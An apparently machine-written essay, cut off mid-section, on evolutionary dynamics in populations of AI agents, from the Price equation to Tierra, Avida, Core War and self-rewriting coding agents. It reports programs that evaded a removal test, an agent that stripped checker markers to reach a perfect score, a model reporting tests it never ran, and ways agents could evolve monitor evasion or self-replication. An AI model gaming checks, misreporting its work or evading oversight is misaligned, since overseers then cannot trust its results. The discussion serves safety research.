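1. Parents with more offspring count for more in the next generation, so its average trait is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), which equals E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).
2. Subtracting the old average, E(*z*), gives the change: E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).
3. Because E(*w*) is 1, E(*z*) equals E(*w*)E(*z*), and E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*) is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *z*.

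The result is

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The other term, which biologists call transmission, is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by how many offspring each parent has.

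Suppose three agents write 100, 200 and 300 tokens per answer, and leave two, one and no offspring respectively. If the offspring are exact copies, the average falls from 200 to 133 tokens, and the covariance between answer length and number of offspring is −67. Now suppose a language model rewrites each offspring's prompt, which adds 67 tokens per answer on average. The average stays at 200 although selection is as strong as before, so someone who watched only the average would miss the selection.

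Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the transmission term covers everything apart from selection, including lightning strikes. For agents, it would include rewritten prompts, edits to memory, and a provider's decision to replace the underlying model for every copy at once.

Critics call the Price equation a tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner agrees that it predicts nothing, but replies that a child learning football does need to know that goals decide the game. For agents, the equation is most useful for explaining changes that have already happened. An operator with records of each agent's ancestry can calculate how much each term contributed to an observed change, which affects how to respond.

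In *Evolving Deception* (2026), all of the change in the population came from transmission. Agents in a simulated bidding contest rewrote their own strategies after competing and drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies remained viable. No agent replaced another, so a rule about which agents to copy would have made no difference. To prevent the drift, the operator would have to change how the agents revise their strategies.

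### When average fitness must rise

The trait in the equation can be fitness itself. Let *f* be an agent's number of offspring, so that *w* is *f* divided by the average of *f*. If copies are exact and each type's fitness stays the same, the transmission term is zero, and Harris shows that the equation reduces to

change in average fitness = Var(*f*) / average *f*

Variance can't be negative, so average fitness rises until every remaining agent has the same fitness. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

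The theorem does not guarantee that average fitness will rise. Mutation can lower average fitness faster than selection raises it, and Harris finds that average fitness need not rise among AIs that design their own successors either. Fisher expected a worsening environment to cancel much of the gain from selection. According to *Host–parasite coevolution*, he thought that the evolution of other organisms probably contributed more to this worsening than changes in climate. The environment can worsen for agents too, when defenders patch the machines the agents use or when rival agents bid down the price of a job.

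### One better agent in a hundred

Suppose that 99 agents leave one descendant each per generation, and one agent leaves 1.5 on average. All copies are exact. After *t* generations, the share of the better type is

1.5^*t* / (1.5^*t* + 99)

The fitter variant's share of the population rises from 1% to about 1.5% in the first generation, reaches 7% in the fifth, and goes from 47% to 57% in the twelfth. By the twentieth it is 97%. Average fitness rises from 1.005 to about 1.0075 in the first generation, which is exactly the increase given by Fisher's theorem.

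Change is slow at first because nearly all the agents are alike, so selection has little variance to act on. This makes the new type easy for monitoring to miss early on. An operator who inspects ten agents at random in the fifth generation has about an even chance of seeing none of the new type, although it is the majority seven generations later.

A smaller advantage only delays this. If the better agent leaves 1.05 descendants instead of 1.5, its type first makes up more than half the population in the 95th generation. If a company replaces its agents every night, that takes about three months.

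The calculation treats 1.5 as a certainty, but a single agent's line can die out by chance, as a small outbreak can. In 1922 Fisher noticed that while a new type is rare, one can follow its carriers without considering the rest of the population. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the chance of losing a new type in its first generation at about e^−(1 + *s*), where *s* is its advantage. For an advantage of 0.5, this is 22%. The chance that the type is ever lost is about 42% for an advantage of 0.5 and about 91% for an advantage of 0.05. Most slightly better variants therefore vanish, but a large population produces many of them.

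The Price equation describes one generation at a time, so this twelve-generation forecast also depends on the assumption that the better agent's advantage never changes. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents behave anything like this.

### Twenty agents in two markets

The clearest test so far is a simulated market built by Pilgrim and colleagues. Its agents had to solve problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), with new numbers each round. Each run began with twenty agents, whose prompts Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rewritten from one plain two-sentence original. The model was told only to vary the prompt, with no mention of improvement.

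In the two market conditions, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewrite of one belonging to any of the five survivors with the highest profit per round. The neutral condition had no money, and the software replaced two random agents each round with rewrites of other random agents. The team ran each condition ten times, for 25 rounds.

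| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders with descendants at the end | Share descended from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 | 47% |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 | 32% |

Selection was so fast because of the payment rules. With the fine, an agent needed 80% accuracy to break even, and three wrong answers at the start bankrupted it. With the token charge, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, and an average founder, which wrote more than that, ran out of money in the fifth round. In the last round the average agent still wrote 160 tokens and lost 60 units, which suggests that selection would have kept shortening answers if the experiment had continued.

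The rise in the neutral condition was not statistically significant, but it gives a baseline for the two markets. Compared with the neutral condition, accuracy ended significantly higher in the market that fined mistakes, while accuracy and token use were both significantly lower in the market that charged for tokens. Token use rose to 443 in the market that fined mistakes, but selection might not explain any of that increase, since the neutral agents reached 383.

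A rough calculation suggests that rewriting played a small part in the gain in accuracy. The neutral condition had about 48 rewrites per run after the founders, and the market with fines had about 19. If the rise of 29 percentage points in the neutral condition was real and built up evenly with each rewrite, rewriting would account for about 11 of the 57 points gained in the market with fines.

In eight of the ten runs with the token charge, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. This happened in none of the neutral runs. Both conditions replaced about two agents a round, so turnover alone doesn't explain the difference. When one founder's descendants take over, anything else in the founder's prompt can spread with them if the rewrites preserve it.

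### Traits that change together

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nobody paid or charged for it. The Price equation allows this because its first term measures how a trait covaries with fitness, whether or not the trait causes fitness. Agents that wrote less stayed solvent but got more sums wrong, so accuracy had a negative covariance with fitness.

Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was almost as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so it came from the model, not from either market. The researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so it could write out the steps of a calculation only in its visible output. A model that could multiply five-digit numbers without writing anything down would probably not have shown the collapse.

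The standard tool for predicting such effects is an equation by the biologist Russell Lande, which *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* applies to field mustard. For two traits, accuracy (A) and token use (T), it becomes

change in A = *G*ₐₐ*β*ₐ + *G*ₐₜ*β*ₜ

Here *β* is the strength of direct selection on a trait, *G*ₐₐ is the heritable variance in accuracy, and *G*ₐₜ is the heritable covariance between the two traits. The market that charged for tokens did not select directly for accuracy, so *β*ₐ was zero and the whole decline in accuracy came from the second term.

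A market designer might be able to prevent the collapse by charging agents for both tokens and mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues leave this for a later experiment, but their averages allow an estimate. Agents that showed their work wrote 283 more tokens per answer and made 0.84 fewer mistakes than those that didn't. At one unit per token, showing the work pays only if the fine for a mistake is above about 337 units. A smaller fine would still select for agents that don't show their work. The fee per answer would also have to rise, or both kinds of agent would go bankrupt.

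Rewarding the desired result directly can work. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for the right to take the next step in solving a problem. The winner paid its bid to the agent that had taken the previous step, so money from a correct answer flowed back to the agents that had prepared it. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, and rich agents produced modified copies of themselves. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. The average run reached 43.9%, below the 51.9% achieved by one unrestricted agent using the same model.

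Safety test scores are an imperfect guide to how a model will behave. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of beliefs, each with a test score and a separate true value, and selected them by score. Even when the correlation between score and value was 0.8, some deceptive beliefs, which scored well but were harmful, could spread to the entire population. This is a mathematical model and not a test of real AI systems, but the result is plausible because a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance in true value unexplained by the score.

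### Adapting without knowing the rules

The population of agents in Pilgrim's markets came to fit the payment rules well, even though neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts knew those rules.

The mix of prompts in the population changed, though each agent kept the same prompt from its first round to its last. An agent whose prompt happened to call for short answers stayed solvent longer and so had more chances to become a parent. Some rewrites of its prompt happened to be stricter, and agents with those prompts lasted even longer. By the final rounds, prompts in the token market contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory" and "You are a silent calculator". Prompts in the other market included instructions to double-check calculations.

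A common way to monitor agents is to read their reasoning for bad intentions. Doing so would have revealed none here, because these agents did not intend to save money at the customer's expense. The evidence was in the prompts, which anyone could read, and in the comparison between early and late rounds.

The experiment is deliberately artificial. The researchers supplied the mutation operator, and they tuned its instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. They used one model and one kind of arithmetic problem, and the agents could not trade, communicate or copy one another. Most importantly for the risk of runaway replication, the experiment did not select for persistence itself. An agent could stay in the population only by answering sums in a way the payment rule favoured, and it had no means of hiding, copying itself or resisting removal. The results show that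 selection can reshape a population of agents within 25 rounds, but not that it would produce any of those behaviours.

### Users who copy successful users

Selection can also act on people's choices of agent. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) simulated 512 users who each picked a model and told it to be either collective or selfish. The figures here are from a later revision, which used newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini).

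The models wrote their strategies in advance as short programs, which then played three repeated games in groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, players could contribute to a pot that was doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefited if at least half the group contributed. In the common pool game, players drew from a shared stock, such as fish, that shrank if too many players took too much.

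After each generation, every user looked at one randomly chosen other user and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if both had done equally well, and higher if the other had done better. Occasionally a choice changed at random. Half the users started out collective. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs. Welfare efficiency measures how well the group did, with 100% as the best possible result.

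| Game | Group size | Collective users | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users took over in large groups in all three games. Small groups preserved a good deal of cooperation in the public goods and common pool games, but much less in the collective risk game.

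Willis and colleagues think group selection is the likely reason. The Price equation can be split into selection between groups and selection within them. In the public goods game, a player who holds back always earns one unit more per round than a contributor in the same group, so selection within groups favours selfishness. Groups with more contributors earn more, so selection between groups favours cooperation, but only to the extent that groups differ. Larger random groups differ less. If half of all users are collective, the standard deviation of their share is 25 percentage points in groups of 4 and about 6 in groups of 64.

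Those differences would not be enough if players always contributed or always held back. Even in a group of four, a contributor gets back only half of each unit contributed, so holding back would still win overall. But many of the strategies contributed only if enough others had done so in the previous round. In a group of four, one player's refusal can therefore end everyone's cooperation and lose that player the later rewards, whereas in a group of 64 it has almost no effect on what the others do.

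The labels "collective" and "selfish" can also be a poor guide to how well a population does. In the common pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the two attitudes, because even its selfish strategies managed the stock well in small groups. When the researchers made users four times as sensitive to differences in success, the share of collective users fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare efficiency rose slightly, to 94%, because selection had favoured a model whose selfish strategies did little damage in that setting.

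These simulated users care only about results, and their agents are anonymous and can't communicate, which rules out reputations and agreements. Real users also stay with a product out of habit, which weakens selection. The researchers tested a version with a quarter of the original sensitivity. In this version, collective users in groups of 64 kept between 23% and 36% of the population, depending on the game, but welfare efficiency never exceeded 26%.

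## What evolving programs have done in experiments

Researchers in digital evolution study "organisms", short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors inside a simulated computer. The agents in the markets that Pilgrim and colleagues built do not copy themselves. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) note in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that engineers usually breed programs with a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate. Other researchers set no target and let the programs compete for memory and processor time, which selects for persistence.

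### Parasites in Tierra

Thomas Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one hand-written program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. The system gave each program small slices of processor time in turn. It also flipped a random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of copies of the original program contained a mutation. About 375 programs soon filled the memory. From then on, a routine called the "reaper" deleted programs to make room, generally starting with the oldest but moving programs that caused errors up the queue.

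Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, and Ray traced how a single flipped bit could produce one. The original program measured its own length by searching for a marker at each end, and it used a third marker to find its copying routine. The mutation turned this third marker into a duplicate of the end marker. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. But Tierra protected a program's memory only against writing, so the offspring could run a neighbour's copying routine. Parasites had little more than half as much to copy as their hosts, which gave them an advantage until hosts became scarce. Most parasites then had no copying routine within reach and died off, and the hosts recovered.

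Some hosts with 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. When Ray put one parasite between two of them, the parasites multiplied briefly and vanished. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance. Other hosts exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, the routine kept control and made the parasite's processor copy the host from then on. These hosts drove the parasites to extinction.

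Ray had designed none of this. The parasites depended on one decision about permissions, which let every program read and run its neighbours' code.

The burst of new types did not last. In the longest runs, programs of 80-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within another one or two million executed instructions, and Ray saw no lasting shift to another size range after that. Two populations died out soon after their typical program length moved to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. At Tierra's copying error rate, a program that long would pick up between 0.3 and 1.4 mutations per copy, so these populations had probably crossed the same kind of error threshold that nearly ended Hintze's gene ancestor.

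### A complex function in Avida

Tierra's parasite needed only one mutation. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues asked how blind mutations could produce a feature that requires many of them. They used Avida, a similar system with 3,600 organisms, each starting with 50 instructions. Organisms got extra processor time for reading in binary numbers and outputting the correct result of any of nine logic operations. The reward multiplied an organism's speed by between 2 and 32. The hardest operation, EQU, compares two 32-digit binary numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits agree.

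EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine operations earned a reward, but in none of 50 when only EQU did, even though the latter populations produced more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Lenski and colleagues also ran 360 populations in which one or two of the simpler operations earned nothing, and 124 of these evolved EQU. So no particular simpler operation was essential, but EQU evolved only when some simpler operations were also rewarded.

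In one population that the team traced in full, EQU appeared 111 mutational steps after the original program and depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. That mutation disabled a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever carried the damaged version of the program. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, the organism lost the ability.

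Evading a capable monitor is also a complex ability. If Avida is a guide, random mutation would produce it only where partial evasion already helps a copy survive, for example where a clumsy attempt to hide delays its removal by a day. If a defence caught every clumsy attempt immediately, partial evasion would have no such benefit. This protection is weaker against agents that can plan, because a language model can write several coordinated changes at once.

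### Organisms that passed the removal test

According to Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to know how organisms adapt to a high mutation rate. Organisms that replicated faster would have confused the result, so Ofria tried to remove them. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

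Replication rates stayed level at first, then rose. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and replicated quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the tasks that sped them up only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow when the system measured it. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

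These organisms could not intend to deceive anyone. Suppose 1,000 fast mutants arise, and one of them contains code that halts it on the test's inputs. The test deletes the other 999. The survivor passes on both its speed and its halting code. If it and its descendants each leave twice as many offspring as each other organism, they outnumber the rest of a population of 3,600 after twelve generations. The halting code would have had no particular value if the test had not deleted the fast mutants that lacked it.

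Testing each mutant more times would have only partly solved the problem. An organism that performs the forbidden task half the time has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten independent tests, but one that performs it 5% of the time has about a 60% chance. More tests would therefore have selected for organisms that performed the task less often.

The account is anecdotal, with no measured rates, but its logic doesn't depend on anything specific to Avida. The outcome requires a test that decides which copies survive, and inherited behaviour that differs between the test and normal operation. AI agents may meet the second requirement from the start, since some of the models AISI tested identified their environment as simulated. If an operator deletes the copies that misbehave in such a test, the remaining copies may still misbehave in normal operation.

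### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida each started with a program that could already copy itself. The mathematician Nils Barricelli found in early computer experiments, reviewed in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026), that replicators can also arise where nobody has written one. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used no fitness function and filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte programs in BFF, a minimal language in which only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and split the pair again.

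The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the soup, because many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. They ran each version 1,000 times:

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random programs and one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22% |
| Random programs | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random programs, no random mutations, fixed pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |

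Since takeovers were rare in the first 128 epochs and just as common without random mutations, the team concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), revises that conclusion. It tested programs directly for the ability to copy themselves, so it could count replicators that appeared and then died out. In its version of the language, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs in a soup where programs interacted, and after 29 million when programs were purely random. Finding one took only 94,000 random programs with a better mix of bytes, about half of them instructions. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but it was what allowed them to spread.

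Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over nearly all soups within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, replicators spread if the researchers put one in, but none arose by chance. The shortest replicator that they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. A random program has about one chance in 10⁶⁰ of beginning with a particular sequence of 25 bytes. In comparison, the chance of randomly finding a replicator in Knierim's soup was one in 29 million, slightly lower than the chance of guessing three particular bytes.

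How easily a replicator can arise depends on how much a program must contain before its surroundings do the rest of the copying. An AI model has billions of parameters, so it will not arise by chance in a soup of random programs. But an agent that already has permission to start other agents and give them its own files may need only one extra sentence in those files to become a replicator. Nobody has measured how often agents add such a sentence when they edit their own files.

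### What counts as open-ended

Tierra's populations kept reproducing long after they had stopped producing new kinds of program. Researchers call a system open-ended if it never stops producing novelty, but *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that they do not fully agree on a definition. One difficulty, according to *TerraLingua* (2026), is that most definitions make researchers choose in advance what to measure, while an open-ended system produces novelty in ways they cannot fully anticipate.

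Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, handle this by defining open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting the system's *T*-th product after seeing the first *t*. With E for the expected value, the system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

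- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict.
- Learnability: E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*. Seeing more of the history always makes a given later product easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels fails the second because seeing past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

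No experiment can confirm that novelty will continue forever, so Hughes and colleagues also let a system count as open-ended up to a time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated 3D world. It kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training. Novelty then began to level off because the range of tasks and the size of the network were limited. POET evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, and its novelty will level off once the agents can cross every course that its terrain settings allow.

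Most artificial systems similarly stop because their worlds offer a limited number of ways to succeed. One necessary condition that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014 is that evolution must keep creating new opportunities to reproduce. Tierra did this for a while, since each new host was an opportunity for a new parasite, but its programs could do little except copy themselves and interfere with one another's copying. A second obstacle is that blind mutation rarely makes several necessary changes at once, as Avida's populations showed when only EQU earned a reward.

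A population of programs can keep spreading after it stops producing new tactics, but defenders then face a fixed set.

### Language models as the source of mutations

Language models are a promising way around the second obstacle because they can propose changes that make sense together. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. Under the paper's scoring, a warrior earned more the longer it survived and the fewer rivals survived alongside it.

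In each round of the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, repeatedly modified warriors, and the system tested each version in battle. To preserve variety, the system grouped warriors by how many parallel threads they ran and how much memory they reached, and kept the best one in each group. The winner of the round joined the list of opponents for the next. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

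Warriors that the model wrote in a single attempt defeated only 1.7% of human-written warriors on average. The team then used 1,000 iterations of evolution to develop a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists defeated or tied with 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but each specialist defeated or tied with only 27.9% on average. In 96 separate runs, the team instead evolved warriors against a growing list of past winners, and these warriors became steadily better against human-written ones they had never faced. The paper's strongest example defeated 80% of the human-written warriors.

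The best warriors tended to run many threads at once, since an opponent has to stop every thread to eliminate a warrior. This behaviour is close to what people fear from self-copying agents, but the scoring explicitly rewarded survival. The experiment shows that selection for survival can favour multiplying, but not that such selection would arise by itself.

The language model's warriors also changed less in behaviour as the rounds went on, and separate runs came to behave more alike, though their code stayed as varied as before. The experiment's design caused some of the slowing, because each new winner made up a smaller share of the opponents. The growing similarity between runs was unexpected, and Kumar and colleagues compare it to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The trend towards similarity was weak, and their fit suggests that full convergence would take an exponential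 number of rounds, so the warriors had not stopped changing.

Other searches that use language models also lose variety. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) cites four studies from the same year that report this in self-evolving agents, groups of agents generating ideas, code optimisation and programs for graphics processors. *ExpEvolve* (2026) tries to counter it. When the best score stays flat for several generations, the system changes how it generates candidates until the score improves. When Kumar's team removed the mechanism that preserved variety, their warriors did worse.

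*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) finds that the novelty of a model's proposals is almost unrelated to how well its search turns out. Frequent small improvements predict success much better.

Language models therefore seem to remove much of the difficulty of blind mutation, but they add a bias towards what the model already tends to write. They also don't make a small simulated world any larger. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed set of data cannot be open-ended by itself, but could be if something outside the model checks its output, and they suggest the internet as a rich enough environment. *OpenLife* (2026) begins to test this by running agents in the open world instead of a closed simulation. It reports that the agents rewrote their own identities, adapted to a hostile environment and formed social relationships. None of these changes requires an agent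 to reproduce, so they don't yet show what a population of evolving agents would do in the open world.

### From digital organisms to AI agents

Ray kept Tierra inside a simulated computer partly because he feared programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses that were hard to eradicate. He also thought the danger might never arise, because almost any random change breaks real machine code. He wrote that existing viruses and worms were capable of self-replication but "fortunately, not evolution". By 1994, according to the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, he was proposing to release Tierra on the internet so that it could "breed".

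An agent's code is still brittle, but its persona files are not. In this respect, agents are better suited to evolution than the machine code Ray worried about.

Agents would accumulate far fewer blind mutations than digital organisms do, because their generations take much longer. Avida's populations ran for about 15,900 generations, measured by the original program's reproduction time. Palisade's chain of copies took just under an hour per hop, and at that pace the same number of generations would take more than a year and a half. At five days per generation, it would take over two centuries.

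Evolving AI agents may not need many generations to change their behavior. In the simulated market that fined wrong answers, selection only had to find prompts that made the model write out its calculations, which it could already do. Avida's organisms, by contrast, had to assemble the logic function EQU from instructions that did not initially perform it. In the near term, evolution among agents is therefore more likely to bring out abilities and habits that a model already has than to build new ones.

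The digital worlds also made copying easy. Every program in Tierra could claim memory for its offspring, and every new program automatically received processor time. An agent on the open internet has to find a machine to run on and stay there, often while people try to remove it. A company platform where agents can freely start other agents is much closer to Tierra. If the platform also lets agents read and run one another's instruction files, it gives them the same permission that Tierra's parasites exploited.

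## Agents that breed programs or design their successors

In the Core War experiment, a language model wrote mutations for toy programs. The same method now improves software for data centres, and in some systems an agent uses it to improve itself. People still start these searches and decide how programs are scored. One risk is that a search gives a high score to a program its designers did not want. Another is that the winning program keeps running after the search ends.

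### The parts of a search

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. The user supplies a starting program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent from an archive of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
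2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which the system applies to the parent.
4. Evaluators run and score the new program, starting with easy tests so that weak candidates drop out cheaply.
5. If the program is promising, it joins the archive.

Google DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, FunSearch, used small models, evolved functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of model outputs. AlphaEvolve changes hundreds of lines and needs only thousands. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

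AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the language model it runs on. This is a weak form of self-improvement, because the evolved program was training code that can't write edits or start another search. According to Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, any Google Cloud customer can now use the system.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for nearly all real software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their search began with one coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. The model's weights never changed, so only the code around it evolved.

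| Part of the search | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Programs and their scores | Coding agents and their scores |
| Choice of parent | Balances high scores against variety | Favours high scorers with few offspring, but excludes no agent |
| Variation | Gemini models edit the marked blocks | The parent edits its own code |
| Scoring | A function the user writes | Tasks from a coding benchmark |
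| Retention | Promising programs | Any agent that runs and can still edit code |

The retention rule is a fertility test. An agent that has broken its own editing tool can't produce offspring, so the system discards it.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% after 80 iterations over about two weeks. A separate search raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. For example, the agents had learned to edit single lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

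Both self-modification and the archive contributed to the gains. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon levelled off. When the researchers removed the archive, one bad change could hold back everything that followed. In the SWE-bench search, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line before it produced the best agent.

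The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never faced. This was about twice the original agent's score, which suggests that the search did not simply fit its benchmark. Transfer in the other direction is less convincing, because the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only about nine more tasks out of 200 than the original agent, and that difference could be chance. The evolved harness also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the original harness.

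### A perfect score without the work

Zhang, Hu and their team also ran another search, this time for agents that made up tool results less often. Language models sometimes write out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one case, Claude reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

The harness put special markers around the record of every real tool call to detect faked ones. Markers in the model's own text meant that the model was imitating a call. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding faked calls and one for using tools whenever it called the model.

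One agent scored 1.67 by detecting faked tool calls and removing them from the output. Another reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had stopped writing the markers the checker looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker found nothing even though the model could still fake tool calls.

The change looked harmless and may have been an honest attempt to tidy up, since a comment in the new code described it as a switch to a "structured format". The researchers had also hidden the checking code from the agents, because agents gamed the score more often when they could read it. If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the score, the agent that defeated the check is about 20% more likely to become a parent than the agent that did the work, whatever the reason for the change.

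A person found the problem by examining what the agent had done. Later systems take precautions. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), in which long-running agents design and run experiments as part of the search, comes with published audits of access to the evaluation. Hiding an evaluation stops an agent from reading the answers, but the marker case shows that an agent can break an evaluation without having read it.

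### Newer self-rewriting agents

Scores have risen quickly since 2025. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised the Polyglot score of a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% by evolving only its harness. With the same harness, the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 96.9%.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists scores of 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine and 56.7% for an earlier system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. The two systems used different models, so the gap doesn't show which search method is better. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine's main idea is to judge an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be chosen often as a parent if its descendants do well.

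The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed routine to turn test results into instructions for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that routine part of the code the agent can edit. Their agents added a lasting memory and a record of past performance while working on paper review and robot reward design, and these additions still helped when the researchers transferred them to grading mathematics. The researchers say this does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, people still fixed the model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

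### How a search could produce aims of its own

The agent may have removed the markers only to get a better score. It would be more worrying if an agent scored well while pursuing an aim that its designers never chose.

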